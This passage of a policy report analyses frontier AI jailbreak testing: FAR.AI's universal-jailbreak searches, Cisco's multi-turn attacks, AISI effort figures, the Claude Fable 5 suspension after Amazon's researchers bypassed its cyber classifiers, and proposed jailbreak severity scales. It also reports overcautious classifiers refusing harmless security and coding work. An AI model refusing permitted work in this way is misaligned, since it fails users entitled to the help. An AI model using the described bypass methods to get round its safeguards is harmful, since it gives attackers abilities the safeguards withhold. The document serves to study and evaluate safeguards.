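However, random and expert-guided attacks ranked the ten combinations of domain with Grok or Gemini in nearly the same order by success rate (rank correlation 0.93), so the expert was not finding new kinds of weakness. This supports using a cheap random search to find where weak safeguards are weakest. It does not help with Fable 5 and Sol, where neither method found anything to compare.

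The ranking can change when attackers persist. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 models from five developers, which compared single prompts with attacks that continued over several turns after a refusal.

| Model | Success rate, single prompt | Success rate, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
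| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Nova 2 Lite looked comparatively weak against single prompts but had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models against persistent attackers. Cisco also found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate of persistent attacks. FAR.AI ran Grok at its highest reasoning setting, so customers who use a lower one may have less protection than the leaderboard suggests.

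Cisco measured how often attacks succeeded, not whether one technique unlocked a whole domain, so its percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's. They are still a reason to be careful with FAR.AI's statement that its ranking stays the same under every variation it tried. Those variations changed how the attacker screened and confirmed fixed attacks, but none let the attacker adapt.

### Forty times the effort in six months

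The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared many models using skilled people, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of work on more than 30 systems, and AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every one. But the effort its experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of about 40 for certain kinds of malicious request.

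In his talk, Davies, who also works at AISI, gave what look like the underlying figures. The time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, a factor of 42. A curious teenager could manage a 10-minute jailbreak, but most people who might casually try could not manage one that takes 7 hours of expert work.

If the effort had grown by the same factor again over the next six months, AISI would have needed about 290 hours, but it needed six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in spring 2026. This doesn't prove that progress stopped, because AISI's comparison covered only some kinds of request and the safeguards may have come from different developers.

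How much an expert can do in an hour also changes over time. Davies emphasised that attackers improve as defences do. If AISI's testers had become twice as fast, safeguards that take them six hours to break now would have taken them twelve before. Safeguards could therefore have improved even if the time needed to break them stayed the same. For a release decision, though, the current time is what matters, since real attackers also learn.

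More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. Davies found a weak relationship between a model's scores on capability tests and its resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097, meaning capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation). He attributed improvements in safeguards to engineering effort. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. The two models that held up came from companies that had been improving layered safeguards for more than a year, and Grok 4.5 was newer than Grok 4.3 but no better protected overall.

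Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, publishes a different measure for more recent models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In reports from November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons.

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on chemical weapons after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests OpenAI has kept its advantage over Google. But a single success may produce only one answer, so these figures do not measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak for either model.

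### A minimum that some leading models miss

FAR.AI published its results with a proposed requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, a developer should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques from reliably obtaining usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers have already described publicly and use in their products.

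The standard depends on both universality and findability. A technique that works once by luck does not breach it, and neither does one that takes a specialist months to develop. FAR.AI does not set a price below which a jailbreak counts as easily discovered, but its cost tables label safeguards as weak if a universal jailbreak costs less than $500 and strong if it costs more than $5,000. By that scale, Grok 4.5's safeguards were weak in every domain except biology. So were Gemini 3.1 Pro's, apart from its cyber safeguards, for which a universal jailbreak cost $581.

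FAR.AI stresses that passing the standard does not make a model secure, because the standard covers only fixed attacks built from known techniques. Failing is more informative because it shows that attackers can break the model with methods that competing models already stop. Governments could use the standard when buying AI systems or deciding which models to test more thoroughly. It could supplement expert testing but not replace it, since it would not have caught the weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

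The standard also doesn't account for how dangerous the model is. A weak model that answers every question about explosives with information from an encyclopedia would fail, even if it gave attackers nothing new. This omission is defensible for the leading models FAR.AI tested, which are highly capable in several of these domains, but it makes the standard a poor rule for AI models in general.

### What Google and xAI asked of themselves

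The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework applies its strictest safeguard requirements to models that reach a "critical capability level". Google may make such a model generally available only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case for it. The safety case must cover how robust the safeguards are, how likely misuse is and how harmful it would be. The framework does not specify how much effort a jailbreak must require. For a model below the critical level, a universal jailbreak would not by itself trigger this review.

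xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, chose a number. Its risk management framework of August 2025 allowed deployment if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. That is easy to check, but the result depends almost entirely on the wording of the queries. In FAR.AI's control tests, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests when the testers used no jailbreak and asked each one ten times. That is about 4%, which is below one in 20. With any of the 448 universal jailbreaks, the share in at least one domain was 75% or more.

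FAR.AI sent its findings to the companies before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that FAR.AI did not measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker. But each jailbreak it counted worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain. SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

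### Do releases really depend on universality?

Anthropic and OpenAI based their arguments for release largely on universal jailbreaks and how hard they were to find. Google and SpaceXAI were each selling a model on which anyone with the right tools could find a universal jailbreak for a few hundred dollars. If every developer required such jailbreaks to be rare or expensive to find, neither model should have been on sale in that condition.

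Google and SpaceXAI may have released their models without knowing about these universal jailbreaks, since FAR.AI tested the models after release. But both companies could easily have afforded a search costing a few hundred dollars. If they did not know, they had not looked very hard, which suggests that universality was not central to their release decisions in these domains.

The developers may also have judged that the models were not dangerous enough for a universal jailbreak to matter. Google's framework similarly imposes its strictest requirements only above a certain level of capability. On this view, a developer assesses capabilities first and considers whether jailbreaks are universal only if those capabilities are worrying.

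The results for biology fit that explanation best. Developers have worried about biological weapons for longer than about most other forms of misuse, and biology is the only domain in which all four developers' safeguards withstood the random search. Google and SpaceXAI had much weaker safeguards against chemical, nuclear, explosives and cyber requests. So the claim that releases depend on universality seems to hold for particular dangers that a developer has decided to take seriously, and for more of these dangers at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Google and SpaceXAI.

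FAR.AI produced working examples of the cheap jailbreaks, measured how many requests they unlocked and reported what they cost to find. That is far more information than a claim that jailbreaks exist, so these results do not show that existence alone matters to anyone. Google and SpaceXAI had the same information by the time FAR.AI published, so their later releases will be better evidence of how much universality matters to them.

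## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a reported narrow jailbreak leads to a suspension

A month before FAR.AI published its tests, the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 off the market, three days after it went on sale, because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, so the model should have stayed available if release decisions depended only on those.

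### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company reported in its launch post that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Outside red-teaming organisations had not found one for long agentic tasks either, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they used them widely.

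Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to offer to the public. When Fable's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the worst case, a jailbreak could therefore give anyone with an account the abilities Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners.

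A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had notified officials several times before the release and that they had not objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claimed that officials had explicitly approved it.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the distrust to a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models and a more recent one over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company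 when asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon's researchers found a way round the new model's cyber safeguards while testing it. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading laboratory's models. According to a Financial Times report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Jassy raised only the broader concern. At least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios.

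The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have wanted this result. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that he replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief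 executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the company couldn't have the model out.

### What the bypass produced

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it at Anthropic's request. She founded Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, the agency that issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

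According to Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with deliberate ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts that test whether the patches work. Moussouris does not regard this as a jailbreak. Defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thinks a model that can't help with this is of little use to them.

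In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and no exploit code. On 30 June, the company said the method had led Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave an attacker no uplift. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of security experts made the same argument. They added that both commercial and open-source models could reproduce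 the findings.

These comparisons cover only the tasks that Amazon's researchers chose. If the researchers gave Fable easy problems, weaker models would match it even if the technique could also unlock Fable's more dangerous abilities. thezvi, who rejects this argument, illustrates it with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the escape matters more than the flowers.

He also proposed a test to settle the question. It would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not. Testers who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable with the reported technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the technique would have given them no uplift. thezvi expected that result, but neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published such a test.

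The exploit demonstration is the hardest part to classify. Anthropic's later account of what the classifiers should block counts repairs to simple or known vulnerabilities as benign, but lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Fable should refuse. A script that shows a repair has removed a flaw may also show that the flaw existed before the repair, so the same few lines can be a defender's test or the start of an attack. Anthropic and Moussouris consider the script defensive. They may well be right, given how many models could write it, but an official who saw Fable produce working exploit code had reason to be concerned.

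### The government's reasons

Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story. His letter did not explain how the jailbreak created this danger. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on Bloomberg's reading of the same letter, says that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic also complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

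David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon clearly serious. An unnamed senior official went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

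If that claim were true, they would have found something close to a universal jailbreak. But the officials published no evidence for it, and the claim conflicts with the account of the one outside expert known to have read Amazon's report. On 30 June, after working on the report with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

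Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that it would not have imposed export controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. People close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said it had not received the details it needed to do so. In both accounts, Fable was still on sale when the letter arrived.

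In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a congressional committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, and that the order had not needed review by other departments. The letter came only about a day after Jassy's call, which left little time to evaluate a new jailbreak. The reported lobbying by the National Security Agency suggests that the evaluation could have started earlier, but then it would have concerned the model's abilities more than Amazon's finding.

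### The safety margin and the three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic's defence depended on which kinds of request Amazon's technique had got past Fable's classifiers. The company sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk "dual use" work, low-risk "dual use" work, and benign tasks such as debugging. It wants the classifiers to block the first two groups. They also block some requests from the last two, and these form a safety margin, which was much larger for Fable than for any earlier Anthropic model.

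As a simplified example of how the margin works, suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and requests become harmful at 60. If the classifier blocks everything above 60, an attacker who finds a wording that lowers scores by ten points can get a harmful request through by lowering its score from 65 to 55. If the classifier blocks everything above 45, the same wording doesn't get harmful requests through. It is then only a minor jailbreak, which gets through harmless requests that would otherwise be blocked, such as one whose score drops from 50 to 40.

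| Kind of jailbreak | What it unblocks | In the example | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, sometimes ambiguous ones | Lowers scores by 10 points | Very unlikely to be harmful |
| Narrow harmful | A specific harmful behaviour | Lowers one kind of harmful request from 80 to 40 | Typically low to moderate severity |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Lowers every score by 60 points | The most concerning kind |

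Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June as minor. That judgement is easier to accept for the vulnerabilities than for the exploit code. It also depends on how well the technique would work on more dangerous requests. In the example, a wording that lowers a score of 50 to 40 might lower an 80 to 70, which would leave the request blocked, or to 40, which would let it through. Because Amazon used known and planted flaws, its results are little help in judging which is more likely.

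The margin also has a commercial purpose, because it lets Anthropic release a model before its classifiers can precisely separate harmful from harmless work. Anthropic wrote that waiting for a more refined version of Fable's biology classifier, which is equally broad, would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Releasing earlier meant that users had more harmless requests refused. According to the experts' open letter, Fable's excessive caution became a joke among security workers on launch day.

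### A repair that sends the work to another model

Anthropic and the government worked on a repair for about two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, but the restrictions on Fable stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. Bove (2026) called this the start of a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

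Anthropic repaired the safeguards with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Like OpenAI's result for its repaired GPT-5.6 safeguards, that figure applies to one known technique. Anthropic also said that the answers that still get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its opinion is hard to reconcile with the decision to suspend the model.

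When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the fix therefore changes which model does the work but may not prevent it. It would improve security only if the technique could also have elicited abilities that Fable has and Opus 4.8 lacks, a concern Anthropic considered unfounded.

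Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Even a small error rate can affect many people, because nearly all sessions are harmless. For example, if 100 of every million coding sessions used the technique, a classifier that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions to stop those 99.

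In June, Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defence. The first prediction looks too strong, since the new classifier stops nearly every use of the technique. The second agrees with what Anthropic itself reported. In July, Moussouris still objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that obstruct defenders, and pointed out that bugs do not disappear when a model gets worse at finding them.

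Something other than the classifier may have persuaded the government. Lutnick's announcement referred only to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, and had promised to share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government tests.

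### Would this standard halt every release?

On the night of the suspension, Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if the government recalled every model with such a jailbreak, but officials described more limited rules. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Under a rule limited to models above that bar, a narrow jailbreak could keep Fable off the market without affecting weaker models. The rule would cover more models over time if, as Moussouris expected, many others matched Fable and Mythos within months. The administration did not publish the bar, so it is unclear exactly which models such a rule would cover.

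Officials also suggested that a developer could keep its model on sale by quickly fixing a reported jailbreak. Such a rule would not halt the industry either. It resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI already promise to do, and most companies could comply if the government gave them the details and enough time. Ninety minutes is not enough, since Anthropic estimated in 2025 that an ordinary adjustment to its biology classifiers would take one to ten days.

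The administration suspended Fable over a technique that, by most accounts, unlocked much less than the universal jailbreak AISI had found for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It left GPT-5.5 on sale, although AISI could not confirm the repair. This difference shows that the government was not applying a general rule about jailbreaks, and suggests that the breadth of a jailbreak did not determine which model it suspended.

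Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who thought some export restrictions might be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's approach had been the opposite. He questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the decision at all.

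### What moved the decision

Before Amazon tested Fable, the government already had reason to believe that it could be jailbroken. Anthropic had said publicly on 9 June that it probably could not prevent even universal jailbreaks, and that AISI was making progress towards one. Officials took no action for three days, then acted within about a day of hearing that someone had a working technique. This suggests that a demonstrated jailbreak influenced them in a way that Anthropic's general admission had not.

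Officials may have overlooked the admission or underestimated it. One later complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. This is the closest any official came to treating the mere existence of a jailbreak as a reason against release. But the complaint came after the demonstration, and the government hadn't stopped the release when it knew only that a jailbreak was possible.

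According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials also demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. If the government had held to that demand, Fable could not have returned, because any remaining jailbreak would have kept it off the market. Instead, the government accepted a classifier that stops one technique in more than 99% of cases, while Anthropic continued to say that people would find other techniques.

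The ease of the technique also mattered. Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic called the jailbreak relatively simple and meant this as reassurance, but simplicity is reassuring only if the technique unlocks nothing important. A simple jailbreak that unlocked abilities only Mythos has would be among the worst kinds, because people could find it without AISI's skill or privileged access. The two sides were disagreeing about uplift, and the test that could have settled this was never part of the public record.

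Officials justified the order by claiming that the bypass opened Mythos's abilities, which suggests that what the jailbreak unlocked mattered to them, even if they were wrong about it. But they decided so quickly that they may have paid little attention to this. If any successful bypass would have produced the same order, Fable would come close to being a counterexample to the claim that existence alone carries no weight. If, as Warner suspected, the jailbreak was partly a pretext, then neither its existence nor its content explains much of the decision.

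Anthropic's conduct fits the pattern of the earlier cases. It knew about a specific bypass, judged it minor and kept selling the model until a legal order stopped it. But the case shows that a government can force a model's withdrawal over a narrow jailbreak, even if nobody has a universal one, particularly when it considers the model exceptionally capable and distrusts the developer. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they do not follow the administration's preferred process. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also presented the episode as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models.

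Without such standards, developers have an incentive to keep the safety margin small. Amazon's researchers had a refusal to bypass only because Fable wouldn't review code that other models would review without any trick. The more harmless requests a developer blocks, the more refusals testers can try to bypass, and each success can look like a broken safeguard to someone who doesn't know where the margin ends. In response, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon and other companies for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

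## Scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

When Claude Fable 5 went back on sale in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Developers and governments had no agreed terms for discussing jailbreaks, and Anthropic wanted the scale to provide them. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar scale for all developers. Both scales score a jailbreak's universality, findability and uplift, then combine the scores. They cover only cyberattacks. Assessors also need a working technique to score, so neither scale can rate a jailbreak that someone merely claims exists.

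Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic cited CVSS as the model for its scale, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026).

### Anthropic's four axes

On Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two describe how quickly it could lead to real attacks.

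| Axis | What assessors judge | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing the attacker could not already do | Expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
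| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or as good as public |

Capability gain rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization rates how little skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use may still produce attacks that no human hacker could write, and would then score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws and only one is real, the attacker needs an expert to pick it out, so the gain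 is smaller.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it only repeats what tutorials teach.

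Assessors rate a jailbreak CJS-0 if it scores zero for capability gain, and they don't score it on the other axes. For all other jailbreaks, they can use judgement to raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it: the model has produced something dangerous enough that it alone needs a response, the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or the jailbreak is materially worse when combined with others that are still unfixed.

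The zero rule builds Anthropic's defence of Fable into the scale, but the scale would not have settled the disagreement over Amazon's technique. The technique would score zero for capability gain based on Anthropic's tests with weaker models, but near the top for both gain and breadth based on the official claim that it unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how a jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools improve. In two of its three examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model in that month and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool can do. In the third, someone does the same with a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

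Suppose that all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and that the technique finds only this flaw, takes some skill to use and is known only to the person who discovered it. In 2021 the jailbreak might have scored 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, a total of 6 out of 16. That is low for a jailbreak that has just exposed computers around the world, but assessors can use their judgement to raise the level. Anthropic names a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

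Capability gain need not drop from 4 to 0 all at once, because in Mitchell's account a technique also counts as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires. If a rival tool took a month to find a flaw that the jailbroken model finds in an hour, the gain would be smaller than before but not zero.

The rating applies to the jailbreak, not to the software flaw. A server left unpatched since 2021 is still just as easy to attack through Log4Shell, but the attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to learn how.

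### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. According to Kumari's *Explained*, in Business Standard, the framework is meant to rank successful cyber jailbreaks so that developers know which to fix first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scoring in more detail.

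Assessors score four components from 0 to 3 each. Capability gain and capability scope make up the jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Assessors then add severity and likelihood to reach a final rating between low and critical.

| | Anthropic's CJS scale | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
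| Highest capability gain | Expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | No better than existing tools, so standard policies and security ratings apply |
| Lowest breadth or scope | One vulnerability | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique |
| Highest breadth or scope | Many targets or kinds of attack | At least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
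| Highest ease of use | Works almost immediately | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Lowest discoverability | Months of specialist work, or confidential | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Effect of capability gain on the rest | Only a zero overrides the other scores | Acts as both floor and ceiling |
| Status | Early draft, open to feedback | Version 1.0, open for comment until 21 December 2026 |

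Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the second. The Forum advises against relying on its framework while it collects comments.

Anthropic's scale defines the highest capability gain by what the attacker can accomplish, whereas the Forum's defines it by how much of the model's own ability the jailbreak restores. A jailbreak that completely unlocked a mediocre model would seem to score 3 on the Forum's scale, since the model performs as if it had no safeguards, but also 0, since attackers already have better tools. The 0 should presumably apply, because otherwise the Forum's scale would rate attacks on weak models as severely as attacks on the best ones.

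Using capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling should also limit how far the other scores can move the result. A jailbreak that adds little capability would not be rated high just because it is easy to find, and one that adds a great deal would not be rated low just because few people know about it. How well this works depends on where the Forum sets the limits for each score.

### A narrow jailbreak and a universal one

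Suppose a narrow jailbreak gets a model to write an attack on one program that would otherwise take a skilled person weeks to write. It works on nothing else, but anyone can copy the prompt from a forum and use it at the first attempt. Suppose also that a universal jailbreak unlocks everything the model can do across unrelated kinds of cyberattack, and that a novice could use it with a single prompt. The only person who knows the universal technique is a trusted tester, who found it with privileged access and reported it in confidence.

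The scores below are illustrative. They assume that every CJS axis goes up to 4 and that the Forum's severity and likelihood are each the sum of two components. They leave out the Forum's floor and ceiling, and any decision by Anthropic's assessors to raise a level.

| | Narrow, CJS | Narrow, Forum | Universal, CJS | Universal, Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
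| Ease of weaponization or deployment | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11 of 16** | **8 of 12** | **12 of 16** | **9 of 12** |

The two jailbreaks differ by only one point on each scale, although the universal one could do far more damage if it became public. If someone posted it online, its total would rise to the maximum, which is 16 on Anthropic's scale and 12 on the Forum's.

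Adding the scores can also rank a weak jailbreak above a dangerous one. A public, universal and easy technique that helped attackers only slightly more than existing tools would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 on the CJS scale, one point more than the secret technique that gives them expert-level help. The Forum's ceiling appears designed to prevent this. Anthropic's scale has an equivalent only when the gain is exactly zero, and its assessors cannot lower the weak jailbreak's level afterwards.

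### How much should secrecy count?

A developer that can fix only one of the two jailbreaks today should probably start with the narrow one, because anyone can already use it, while the universal one is known only to someone who doesn't intend to misuse it. It therefore makes sense to count discoverability when deciding what to fix first. Adding the scores also limits how much secrecy can lower the total, so the universal jailbreak still gets 12 of 16 points. If assessors multiplied the scores instead, a zero for discoverability would make the total zero.

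But the jailbreak may not stay secret, because the tester could leak it or someone else could find it independently. If there were a 5% chance each month that at least one of these happened, the chance that the jailbreak would still be secret after a year would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. A developer that repairs it within a week can almost ignore this risk, but the risk is substantial if the repair takes a year. Anthropic accounts for this risk by treating the lack of a near-term repair as a reason to raise the level, though assessors don't have to raise it.

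A low discoverability score also doesn't always mean that a jailbreak is hard to find. Anthropic scores a technique zero when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if finding it did not take months of specialist work. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 could score zero on this basis, although AISI often developed them within hours. The Forum might give the same score because AISI had privileged access. In both cases the zero would reflect the first searcher's circumstances, and an attacker who started from a related idea might need much less help.

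Developers can influence this score through the terms they set testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological and chemical bounty programmes for requiring confidentiality agreements with no end date. If developers extended the CJS scale to those programmes, these agreements could lower a jailbreak's rating without making the model safer. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks avoids most of this problem. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other developers.

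### A baseline that rivals can move

The case for a moving baseline is strongest for defensive work. Anthropic argues that if many available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable find and fix it too, since blocking Fable would hinder defenders without stopping attackers. Anthropic applies this reasoning to Fable's safeguards as well as the ratings, so it wants the classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find, but treats finding the rest as low-risk. The classifiers would therefore block fewer searches as other models improve.

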